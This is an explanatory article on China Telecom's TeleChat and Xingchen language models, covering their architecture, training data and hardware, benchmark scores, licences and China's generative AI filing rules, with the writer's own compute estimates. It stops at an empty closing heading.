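# China Telecom's TeleChat and Xingchen language models

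## The first TeleChat models and their registration, 2023 to mid 2024

TeleChat is the family of large language models within Xingchen (星辰, "stars"), the AI brand of China Telecom, one of China's big state-owned telephone and internet carriers. A subsidiary, China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology Co., trained the first models, according to its model card, 中电信人工智能科技有限公司's *TeleChat-7B-ms* (2024). The carrier's Institute of Artificial Intelligence (TeleAI) published the models up to TeleChat3. In September 2026 the subsidiary released the next generation under the name Xing, according to 东方财富网's *中国电信旗下企业发布新一代星辰大模型* (2026).

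The first TeleChat models are dense and open-weight. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them. Models read and write text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and in a dense model every token passes through all the parameters. Open-weight means that anyone can download the parameters and run the model, whether or not the training data and code are also released. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Both stages run on AI accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative.

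China Telecom presented a large Xingchen model in Guangzhou on 10 November 2023. Yuan (2023), in *China Telecom launches AI large model with hundreds of billions of parameters*, reported the company's claims about the model's size and its reduced tendency to make things up. The models that China Telecom released to the public from January 2024 were far smaller, and the largest released by mid-2024 had 12 billion parameters. Outsiders could test these smaller TeleChat models but had to rely on the company's claims about the large one.

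### How China Telecom built the models

*TeleChat Technical Report* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three models, with 3, 7 and 12 billion parameters. All three are broadly built like OpenAI's GPT-3, as a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token draws on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. The team changed several parts, mostly in line with Meta's LLaMA models. They encoded each token's position with rotary position embedding, which rotates the token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position. They had first considered another method, ALiBi, but it did not work with Flash Attention v2, a fast implementation of the attention step. They also adopted RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, for stability, and used the SwiGLU activation function in the feed-forward networks.

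| | TeleChat-3B | TeleChat-7B | TeleChat-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 14 | 30 | 38 |
| Attention heads | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Hidden size | 4,096 | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Feed-forward size | 13,312 | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 82,944 | 160,256 | 160,256 |
| Pretraining tokens | 0.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

Assuming a standard layout, the 7B model's dimensions give it roughly 7.2 billion parameters. Each of its 30 layers has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, about 67 million parameters in total, and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 12,288, about 151 million. Together the layers contain 6.5 billion parameters, and the vocabulary vectors add another 0.66 billion.

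The team took its training text from data that China Telecom had built up over decades, and reported that the raw collection was at petabyte scale. It gave the pretraining mix as 45% Chinese, 35% English, 11% code and 9% mathematics. Web pages were the largest source at 22%, followed by documents and reports at 13% and chat data, also at 13%. To clean the data, the team used rules to remove very short or garbled texts, and three rounds of deduplication to remove repeated addresses, documents and paragraphs. A small language model then scored each paragraph by how closely it resembled text of known quality. The team sampled low-scoring paragraphs less often instead of deleting them, to avoid losing specialist material. Finally, it used classifiers to detect violent, inappropriate and "politically sensitive" content, and set them to catch as much as possible, even if that meant many false alarms.

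Training used 80 servers, each with eight A100 chips from the American company Nvidia, for a total of 640 chips, and took one month including downtime, according to the company's technical report by He and colleagues. This provides a baseline for the company's later claim, reported by Jiang in *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained with Chinese chips*, that it trained two larger models entirely on domestic chips.

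Sources disagree on how much text the models were trained on. The 中电信人工智能科技有限公司 card gives 1.5 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 3 trillion for the 12B, while the technical report gives 1.0 trillion and 1.2 trillion. ctyun, China Telecom's cloud business, also gives 3 trillion for the 12B. Further training before the 12B's release in March 2024 may explain its higher figure, but this is less plausible for the 7B, whose weights were released in the same month as the report.

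A rough calculation suggests that the smaller token counts are more consistent with the month of training given in the report. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the three runs would need about 1.4 × 10²³ operations in total. The team reached a peak of 180 trillion operations per second on each chip. At that speed, 640 chips would take about two weeks, which leaves time in the month for interruptions. With the model card's token counts, the same calculation gives 29 days at peak speed with no downtime.

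### Tuning and the long context window

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. Annotators, all native Chinese speakers, produced more than 100,000 samples, and the full tuning set, which included other sources, had 4 million. The annotators were told to put helpfulness first, except on politics, violence and pornography, where safety took precedence. The team also tried adding random noise to the model's input vectors, a published technique for reducing overfitting. With limited data, human judges preferred the version trained with noise 55% of the time, but with the full set they preferred it only 48% of the time.

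During the same stage the team extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Pretraining had used passages of 4,096 tokens. Fine-tuning ran for 3,000 steps at 8,192 tokens and another 1,000 at 16,384. Two mathematical adjustments, one to the position encoding and one to the attention step, were meant to extend the window further, to 96,000 tokens. The evidence is a test on Wikipedia text of the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts what comes next (lower is better). At 98,304 tokens the unmodified 7B model scored 448 and the fully adjusted one 7.7. Low perplexity shows that the model can still predict text when the input is long, but it is weaker evidence that the model can find and use a fact in the middle of that input. At 4,096 tokens the adjusted model did worse than the original, scoring 8.0 compared with 4.7.

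The last step was reinforcement learning. Annotators sorted the model's answers into good, medium and bad, and the team used pairs of these answers to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. The team then trained TeleChat for 400 steps, using the reward model's scores as feedback. Oddly, the reward model picked the better answer in 86.4% of the good-against-medium pairs but in only 70.1% of the good-against-bad pairs, which ought to be easier. The shares of the three kinds of pair in the same table also add up to 105%, so some of the figures are probably in the wrong column.

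In an experiment on made-up answers, He and colleagues tested TeleChat on a Chinese factual question-answering task. The model alone was right 19% of the time. Accuracy rose to 69% when the team searched a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them, and added the ten most relevant chains of facts to the prompt. Most of that gain came from the database, but the setup is a realistic example of how a carrier would deploy a small model for its business customers.

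### What China Telecom released

According to Tele-AI's *星辰语义大模型-TeleChat* (2024), the 7B chat model was released on 10 January 2024, a Chinese text dataset a day later, the 12B chat model on 20 March, an improved TeleChat-12B-V2 on 16 May and a 1B chat model on 28 June. The 7B and 12B chat models, which are the versions after tuning, also came in compressed versions that need less memory. The weights were posted on Hugging Face, the American model-sharing site, and on its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, and the code on GitHub and Gitee. The 3B model in the technical report is not among the releases.

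According to *Tele-AI/Telechat* on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the dataset holds about 270 million records of Chinese text, roughly 1 terabyte before compression. This was a large release for the time, since most developers of open-weight models published no training text. But the team had collected data on the scale of a petabyte, about a thousand times as much, so nobody could retrain TeleChat from this dataset.

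Tele-AI's *telechat-7B* (2024) and *TeleChat-12B* repositories are both tagged Apache-2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. But on 10 January 2024 a contributor also uploaded a separate "TeleChat model community licence agreement" (TeleChat模型社区许可协议) to the 7B repository. A company that wanted to sell a product built on TeleChat therefore could not safely rely on the tag. It would have to check the agreement for conditions on commercial use, and probably ask China Telecom which licence governs.

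### How the 7B model scored

The technical report gives benchmark results only for the 7B chat model, although the announced release also included the 12B. China Telecom's team ran most of the TeleChat tests itself, using the methods of OpenCompass, an open evaluation project, and copied the rival models' scores from the OpenCompass leaderboard. The comparison therefore uses one published method, but nobody outside the company produced TeleChat's scores.

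| Test (score in %) | TeleChat-7B | LLaMA 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | ChatGLM 3-6B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English exam questions) | 54.4 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 56.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 63.1 | 31.9 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 59.3 |
| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | 64.3 | 31.5 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| AGIEval (admission tests) | 46.8 | 28.5 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| GAOKAO (Chinese college entrance) | 57.7 | 16.1 | 39.7 | 49.3 | 63.3 |
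| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 36.7 | 26.3 | 32.8 | 56.7 | 52.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 10.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.6 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 61.0 | 26.2 |

TeleChat-7B was good at Chinese exam questions for a small model, but weak at arithmetic and code. It led its size class on C-Eval, CMMLU and AGIEval. Alibaba's Qwen-7B beat it on MMLU and on the college entrance questions, and Qwen-14B, twice the size, beat it on all eight tests. In their paper, He and colleagues call its reasoning and coding "significantly better" than that of other models of the same size, apart from ChatGLM 3 and Qwen, but its lead over Baichuan 2 on HumanEval is two problems out of 164. They also write that TeleChat outperformed all the baselines on CSL, a test of matching Chinese abstracts to keywords, but in their table InternLM-7B scores 70 and TeleChat 66.8.

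In January 2024 the paper's abstract described the models as "comparable" to other open models of similar size. *TeleChat*, a later conference version, called them "state-of-the-art", but the scores reported in January fit "comparable" better.

### Registration under the generative AI rules

Chinese law requires registration for offering a chatbot to the public, not for training a model. This requirement is based on the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August. Article 2 applies them to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public within China. It exempts companies, universities and institutes that develop or use the technology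 without offering it to the public in China.

Article 17 of the Measures requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The phrase is vague, and a chatbot open to everyone easily falls under it. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, treat this duty as the core requirement of the Measures. They also report that companies took the new rules seriously. Two weeks before the Measures came into force, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits.

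In practice there are three procedures, and company announcements tend to blur them. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the website of the Guangzhou city government, sets them apart:

- Algorithm filing (算法备案) rests on separate rules for recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider enters its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a safety self-assessment and a text for public display in an online system.
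- Generative AI filing (备案), which the guide calls large-model filing, goes through the provincial office of the CAC up to the national one. A service that passes receives a number, which the CAC publishes. English-language sources usually mean this procedure when they write "registration".
- Enrolment (登记) is for public services that call a model with an existing filing, for instance through an API, the interface by which one program uses another. Local offices handle it.

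In the security assessment, officials and companies examine what a model writes. Testers ask it questions from a prepared bank and check the answers for forbidden content. They also check that the model declines requests for illegal or politically unacceptable content but still answers ordinary questions that touch on sensitive subjects. China later turned the assessment requirements into a national standard, available in English as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET notes that the final text adds detail on training data, such as keeping out personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works. It doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the pace of competition among Chinese developers. The TeleChat report describes political filtering and instructions to annotators that fit these requirements,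 but it does not link them to a filing.

TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) reported that the first approvals came in August and November 2023, and that 14 more in January 2024 brought the total to over 40. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gave the CAC's figure as 64 by December 2023, so press counts from this period are unreliable. According to DataGuidance's *China* (2024), the CAC began publishing an official list of each model's name, filing entity, territory and registration number on 2 April 2024.

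The list has since grown quickly, to 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, with another 955 applications enrolled, according to the regulator's notice of 20 November, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices also publish their own notices. Beijing alone had 325 filings by 28 October, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

Proof of Xingchen's registration would be an entry on that list with a product name, a China Telecom company, a territory and a number. A company statement about a "double filing" (双备案), meaning the algorithm filing and the generative AI filing, only indicates which two lists to check. The 国家网信办 notice gives totals in its text without naming any service, so it does not confirm or rule out a filing by China Telecom. Users can also check public AI applications themselves, which the same notice requires to show the name and filing or enrolment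 number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product page. Even a confirmed entry under the Xingchen name might not identify a TeleChat version, because Xingchen is a brand for many models.

An entry would also not show how capable the model is. The assessment concerns the safety of a service, and a company can obtain a filing without having trained a foundation model. Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company obtained one in 2025 for a car assistant that runs on Douyin's Skylark model, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The published details also omit the training hardware, so a filing could neither support nor undermine a later claim about training on Chinese chips. He and colleagues report that the first TeleChat models were trained on Nvidia chips.

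Under Article 2, the Measures do not apply to a laboratory, in China or abroad, that downloads TeleChat-7B from Hugging Face for its own experiments. Its right to use the weights comes from the licence. A Chinese start-up that builds a public chatbot on the same weights is covered by the Measures and has to go to its local CAC office about its own service, even if China Telecom has a registration number for Xingchen.

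## TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1, and the claim of fully domestic training, 2024 to 2025

China Telecom's next documented model after the small TeleChats, Tele-FLM, was also trained on American chips. TeleAI built it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (Li, Yao and colleagues, April 2024) describes a dense model with 52 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens with about twice as much English as Chinese. Training took about two months on 896 Nvidia A800 chips, including downtime.

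The same partners then enlarged the model to 102 billion parameters, and then to 1,084 billion. *52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did this without losing what the smaller model had learned. The added parts have a multiplier that starts at zero, so the larger network initially gives the same output as the smaller one. The multiplier then rises gradually to one. New layers start as copies of existing ones, preferably those that change their input least.

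The resulting model, Tele-FLM-1T, was trained on only 15.7 billion tokens at its full size, compared with 2 trillion tokens at 52 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens at 102 billion parameters. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the last stage used about a tenth of the total computation. The team lacked the resources for a full benchmark evaluation. Their paper does not name the hardware used for the two later stages. The weights are on Hugging Face under the Apache-2.0 licence, in CofeAI's *Tele-FLM-1T* repository.

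### The September 2024 announcement

In September 2024 TeleAI announced that it had trained two models, TeleChat2-115B and an unnamed model with 1 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese-made chips. It said it had used tens of thousands of chips and, as Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post, called the result "total self-sufficiency in domestic LLM training". It did not say who supplied the chips.

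Huawei was the likely supplier of the chips. Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips* reported that China Telecom had previously said it used Huawei's Ascend processors. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *China Trained a 1-Trillion-Parameter LLM Using Only Domestic Chips*, found another hint on the project's GitHub page, which mentioned compatibility with Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 training server.

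Neither the press reports nor the Tele-FLM papers identify the unnamed model as Tele-FLM-1T, which TeleAI had described two months earlier. There is good reason to doubt that they are the same model. Tele-FLM-1T grew out of a model trained on Nvidia chips, so if it was the unnamed model, the claim of entirely domestic training was false for it. The later technical report on TeleChat2 describes no trillion-parameter model and lists none among its releases. TeleChat2-115B was therefore the only model covered by the September claim that outsiders could test.

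### The chips and the cluster

In July 2025, *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified Huawei as the hardware supplier. It states that TeleAI trained all three series on 8,000 Ascend chips (NPUs) in an Atlas 900 A2 cluster at China Telecom's Shanghai computing centre, using Huawei's MindSpore framework. It also thanks two Huawei groups for engineering support. It does not say which Ascend version TeleAI used, but the 910B is likely, since RCR Wireless News' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* names that chip for the successor, TeleChat3.

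Eight thousand is fewer than "tens of thousands", and the difference may come from the second model or from translation. Chinese companies use 万卡, "ten thousand cards", to label a class of cluster, as in Tianyi Cloud's *2024年世界人工智能大会隆重召开,天翼云以科技创新驱动高质量发展* (2024), and the phrase is easily translated as "tens of thousands". For comparison, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered more than 100,000 Ascend chips in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to a Reuters report cited by Silicon UK.

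The team split the 115B model into stages, each on its own group of chips, and passed small batches of text through them in turn. Chips sit idle while this pipeline fills and empties. Adding more chips makes this worse, because the team had to limit how much text went into each training step, which left fewer small batches for each pipeline. The team reduced the idle time by giving each group several separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block.

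Wang and colleagues measure efficiency as the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that went into useful arithmetic. It was 36.3% on 512 chips, 33.8% on 4,096 and 34.1% on 6,144, so it fell only slightly as the cluster grew.

Hardware failures caused most of the interruptions. The report lists 184 hardware failures during pretraining, including 36 in optical modules, which connect the servers, and 33 in the high-bandwidth memory beside the processors. Only eight were classed as AI core or NPU failures. After the team improved inspection and recovery, core hardware ran for an average of four days between failures, and the longest unbroken training session lasted 288 hours. These figures are hard to reconcile with 184 failures unless many of them came early or did not stop the training. The team also complains that error codes were hard to interpret and that it lacked good tools for finding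 the faulty machine. These details make the account more believable, since a company writing only for publicity would have had little reason to include them.

### Could 8,000 chips have done it?

Pretraining the 115B model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 115 billion × 10 trillion = 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Wang and colleagues give no peak speed for their chips. The Nvidia A800 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, according to *FLM-101B* (2023), a paper on an earlier model in the Tele-FLM line. If the Ascend chips had the same peak and ran at 34% of it, the calculation is:

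6.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.34) ≈ 8.1 million seconds, or 94 days.

A second estimate uses reported throughput, so it does not need the assumption about peak speed. TeleAI's *星辰语义大模型 TeleChat2*, the MindSpore version of the model's documentation, reports that each chip processes 158 tokens per second when fine-tuning the 115B model. At that rate, 8,000 chips would process 10 trillion tokens in 92 days. With 6,144 chips, the number used in the largest pretraining run in the technical report's efficiency table, it would take 119 days. Training the 35B model on all 8,000 chips, at 516 tokens per second per chip, would add 28 days.

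The dates allow for this. *China's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card computing power cluster started construction* (2024), a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, is dated January 2024, and by early July Tianyi Cloud (ctyun) described its Shanghai and Beijing clusters as built and running. If TeleAI used the Shanghai cluster and began by about June, a run of three to four months could have finished by late September.

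Training a dense trillion-parameter model on the same 10 trillion tokens would have taken 8,000 chips more than two years. The unnamed model must therefore have been trained on far less text or with many more chips, or have used only some of its parameters for each token.

The estimates show that the company's account of TeleChat2-115B is feasible and consistent, but they don't show which chips were used to train the model. The speed and efficiency figures come from TeleAI itself.

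### How TeleAI trained the three series

The architecture barely changed from the first TeleChat. The 115B model adds grouped-query attention, in which 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, the stored data used to relate each token to earlier ones. This cuts the memory needed for that data to an eighth.

The main change was the amount of training text, which grew from 3 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, according to Wang and colleagues. The team tested different data mixtures on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that cutting the share of English too far hurt performance, which they attribute partly to the lower quality of the available Chinese text. During the main run, they checked the model every 100 billion tokens and added more data in areas where it was weak, with more mathematics and code towards the end.

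Most of pretraining used passages of 8,000 tokens. The team then lengthened them in steps, to 128,000 for the 115B model and 256,000 for the 35B, training on about 50 billion tokens at each step. They also slowed the rotation that encodes each token's position, so that the model could tell distant positions apart. In a test of finding a fact hidden in a long document, the 115B base model did well at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. This is better evidence of usable long context than the perplexity test for the first TeleChat. However, lengthening the window lowered the 35B model's score on Chinese college entrance questions from 68.6 to 59.1.

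TeleChat2 then went through two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the team trained it on answers written by people or generated by "high-performance models", which the report does not name. For mathematics and code, the team kept generated answers only if they passed an automatic check.

The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

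−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β, which TeleAI set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. TeleAI also added a term that directly rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answer.

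The preference data came partly from other companies' models. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from "a pool of state-of-the-art open-source and proprietary models", as well as from TeleChat models. Rejected answers always came from TeleChat models, while preferred answers could come from any model in the pool if they scored at least 8 out of 10 and at least two points more than the rejected one, with ties going to TeleChat. This produced 98,273 pairs. The report does not name the outside models or state how many of the preferred answers came from them.

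TeleChat2.5 and T1 went through further pretraining on specialist data, then fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. TeleChat2.5 answers quickly, while T1 first writes out a long chain of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program compared final mathematics answers with the known ones and ran code against tests. The team skipped problems that the model always or never solved, since it could learn nothing from them. On tasks that needed a software tool, the model scored +1 for a perfectly formed and correct call and −1 for anything else.

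### How the models scored

The report's abstract states that T1-115B outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o. The evidence comes from four tests: MATH500 (competition mathematics), AlignBench (683 questions in Chinese, scored out of 10 by another model), IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) and BFCL (calling software functions).

| Model | MATH500 | AlignBench | IFEval | BFCL |
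|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With long reasoning** | | | | |
| T1-115B | 94.0 | 8.22 | 80.15 | 83.39 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 90.0 | 7.91 | 79.07 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2 | 8.43 | 83.70 | 88.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.0 | 8.27 | 85.92 | 86.82 |
| **Without long reasoning** | | | | |
| TeleChat2-115B | 72.0 | 7.76 | 79.25 | 77.47 |
| TeleChat2.5-115B | 87.0 | 7.94 | 80.93 | 83.39 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 75.0 | 7.49 | 80.18 | 78.65 |
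| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0 | 7.62 | 83.70 | 79.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.2 | 8.06 | 86.10 | 77.66 |

T1-115B beat o1-mini on the three tests given to both. It also beat GPT-4o on three of four tests and effectively tied on the fourth, IFEval, where it scored 0.03 points lower. TeleChat2.5-115B beat GPT-4o on all four, and that comparison is fairer because neither model writes out long reasoning before answering.

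By July 2025, o1-mini, the smaller and cheaper of OpenAI's first reasoning models, was ten months old, and the GPT-4o version in the comparison was eight months old. T1 did worse against newer Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1 beat it on all four tests, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B beat it on three with less than a third of the parameters.

Before any context extension, the 115B base model beat Qwen2.5-72B on eight of 19 tests. It was stronger in mathematics but scored lower on all four programming tests.

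TeleAI's figures are also inconsistent. The model card, TeleAI's *TeleChat2.5*, gives TeleChat2.5-35B a score of 85 on MATH500, while the technical report gives 77. For TeleChat2-115B, the card gives 75 and the report 72. The report's six TeleChat scores on this test are all whole numbers, although scores on a 500-problem test can vary in steps of 0.2 points, so the team probably rounded them or used a sample. Because the company's own documents differ by as much as eight points, a four-point lead over o1-mini is weak evidence.

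### Release and licences

TeleAI released the weights of six tuned models, a 35B and a 115B version in each of the three series. SourcePulse, a site that summarises software projects, lists further TeleChat2 models from 3 billion parameters upwards. According to SourcePulse's *TeleChat2*, the licence is the company's own community agreement, and commercial users must apply by email for permission. These terms are more restrictive than those of Apache-2.0, the licence tagged on the first TeleChat repositories.

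The terms for TeleChat2.5 are less clear. The European Open Source AI Index, in its entry on Tele-AI, found no licence attached to the model. The model card has a notice against using TeleChat2.5 in internet services that lack a security review and a filing, but the notice does not grant the right to use the weights. The index also found no documentation of the pretraining or tuning data, no base model and no peer-reviewed paper, though it credited the technical report with describing the hardware. Its verdict on the training code is less reliable because the link it gives leads to Alibaba's Qwen3 project.

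### What "entirely domestic" covers

TeleAI claims in its documentation that TeleChat2 was trained "entirely" on domestic computing power and a domestic framework. The claim is strongest for the design of the AI chips, since Ascend is Huawei's own line. But the Atlas 800T A2 servers use Huawei's Kunpeng 920 as their general-purpose processor, and The Register noted that Huawei builds it on the architecture of Arm, a British company.

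TeleAI does not say in its documents who manufactured the chips. According to press reports from October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die, the silicon that does the computing, made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei responded that it had not produced chips through TSMC since the United States tightened its export rules in 2020. A year later, TechInsights reported TSMC dies in samples of the 910C as well, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, also makes Ascend dies, so these findings do not settle where the chips in Shanghai came from, but they do show that an Ascend chip is not necessarily Chinese-made. Wang and colleagues also do not name the maker of the memory involved in the 33 failures in Shanghai.

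On software, the claim holds for pretraining, which ran on MindSpore, but not for all of the work on TeleChat2.5 and T1. For reinforcement learning, the team used OpenRLHF, an open-source framework built on PyTorch, which originated at Meta. To generate answers for the preference data, it used vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. The TeleChat2.5 model card makes a weaker claim than the TeleChat2 documentation. It says the models were developed and trained on domestic computing power, but it omits the word "entirely" and does not mention the framework.

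The evidence is also weaker for the stages after pretraining. Wang and colleagues state that they trained all three series on the Ascend cluster, but their efficiency figures and failure counts cover only pretraining. They give no comparable record for fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning, which need much less computation and could run on a far smaller machine.

The training data included English text, code from GitHub and questions from StackExchange, both American sites. If any of the unnamed proprietary models in the preference pool were American, TeleChat also learned from answers that American models had produced, quite possibly on Nvidia chips.

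## TeleChat3 and the move to mixture-of-experts models, December 2025 to mid 2026

With TeleChat3, TeleAI moved its largest models to a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small share of the parameters for each token. According to MindSpore (2026), Huawei's training framework project, the first Xingchen mixture-of-experts model was TeleChat2-39B-A12B, released in the first half of 2025. That would mean the unnamed trillion-parameter model of September 2024 was dense, but MindSpore may be counting only published models.

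*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) is the main technical source. It is about training infrastructure and contains no benchmark scores. Of its 54 authors, 17 work for Huawei and the rest for TeleAI.

### How a mixture-of-experts model works

In place of a dense layer's single feed-forward network, a mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller ones, called experts. In the 105B TeleChat3 model, each of the 45 layers has 192 routed experts and one shared expert. A small router scores the routed experts for each token and picks the best four, while the shared expert processes every token. In the standard form, the layer's output for a token vector x is

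y = S(x) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where S is the shared expert, the sum runs over the four chosen experts Eᵢ, and the weights gᵢ come from the router's scores.

Based on the published dimensions, each expert has 3 × 2,560 × 1,536, or 11.8 million, parameters if it uses three matrices, as the first TeleChat's feed-forward networks did. All the experts together then have about 102 billion parameters, nearly the whole model, but each token uses only five experts per layer, or 2.7 billion parameters across the 45 layers. Attention and the vocabulary account for the rest of the 4.7 billion active parameters that MindSpore reports.

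Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 4.7 billion × 15 trillion = 4.2 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of the figure for TeleChat2-115B, despite using 50% more text. At the speed assumed earlier for TeleChat2, training would take about six days on 8,000 Ascend chips, though mixture-of-experts models usually run less efficiently. The design doesn't reduce memory use in the same way, because any of the experts may be used for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 210 gigabytes, too much for three 64-gigabyte Ascend chips.

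Huawei had already tested how many experts to divide such a model into. In experiments with a 20-billion-parameter model, the Pangu Team's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) found that 256 small experts gave a lower training loss than 64 or 128 larger ones with the same number of active parameters, while 512 brought little further improvement. One shared expert plus eight routed ones also did slightly better than nine routed ones.

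The router can fail by sending most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold the busy experts slow down the whole cluster. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to Σ fᵢpᵢ, where fᵢ measures how often the router picks expert i and pᵢ is the average score it gives that expert. In Huawei's tests, a stronger penalty spread the work more evenly but made the model worse at predicting text. Liu and colleagues do not describe how TeleAI balanced the experts in TeleChat3.

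| | 105B | 438B | 1,119B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 45 | 54 | 61 |
| Hidden size | 2,560 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Attention heads | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| Routed experts per layer | 192 | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts used per token | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed-forward size of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Expert parameters used per token (calculated) | 2.7 billion | 15.3 billion | 25.9 billion |

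The team reports training a trillion-parameter model on 8,192 devices, but doesn't say how much text it used or how long the run took. The claim is plausible. The model probably uses around 35 billion parameters per token, including attention. If the devices ran at 30% of the peak speed assumed earlier, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about a month. A dense trillion-parameter model would take more than two years.

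### Multi-head latent attention

TeleChat2 saved memory by having attention heads share keys and values, the model's stored record of earlier tokens. TeleChat3 instead compresses that record using multi-head latent attention, a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The layer multiplies a token's vector h by a matrix W to get a much shorter vector, c = Wh, and stores the content of the keys and values only in that form. When the model processes a later token, each head i uses learned matrices to rebuild its own key, Kᵢc, and value, Vᵢc, for the earlier token. For example, if a layer had 128 heads whose keys and values were each 128 numbers long, storing them in full would take 32,768 numbers per token, 64 times as many as a compressed vector of 512 numbers. Liu and colleagues do not give the length of TeleChat3's compressed vector.

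Rebuilding the keys and values takes extra arithmetic, which suits Ascend chips. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE*, these chips have a lot of computing power relative to how fast they can read memory, so rebuilding uses them better than sharing keys and values does.

### What TeleAI released

MindSpore announced TeleChat3-105B-A4.7-Thinking on 6 January 2026, with weights on Hugging Face, ModelScope and the Chinese site Modelers. TeleAI released a dense model, TeleChat3-36B-Thinking, at the same time. The dense model has about a third as many parameters in total but uses almost eight times as much computation per token. "Thinking" in the names means that both are reasoning models, like T1.

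The developers trained the 105B base model in three stages. The first used mostly general text such as web pages and books, and the second had more science and code. The third used mostly synthetic data, including agent tasks and programming tasks that span a whole code repository. The developers then fine-tuned the model and applied reinforcement learning, using automatic checks for mathematics, code and instruction following, and reward models for writing, comprehension and role-play.

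The 36B weights were available to outsiders, since mlx-community converted them for Apple's MLX software as *TeleChat3-36B-Thinking-bf16* and lists TeleAI's repository as the source. A programming version, TeleChat3-Coder-36B-Thinking, later appeared on Hugging Face among the models linked to the report by Wang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues write that "the TeleChat3 models" are openly released, but the January announcements cover only the 105B and 36B models. The 438B and 1,119B models are known only from the training report.

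TeleChat3's licence is unclear. The MindSpore announcement does not name one. FlagRelease's *TeleChat3-36B-Thinking-mthreads-FlagOS*, a version for chips from the Chinese company Moore Threads, has a licence section, but it gives only the source of the weights and the paper to cite. Commercial users of TeleChat2 had to apply for permission, so companies may also need permission to sell products built on TeleChat3.

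### Checking the arithmetic
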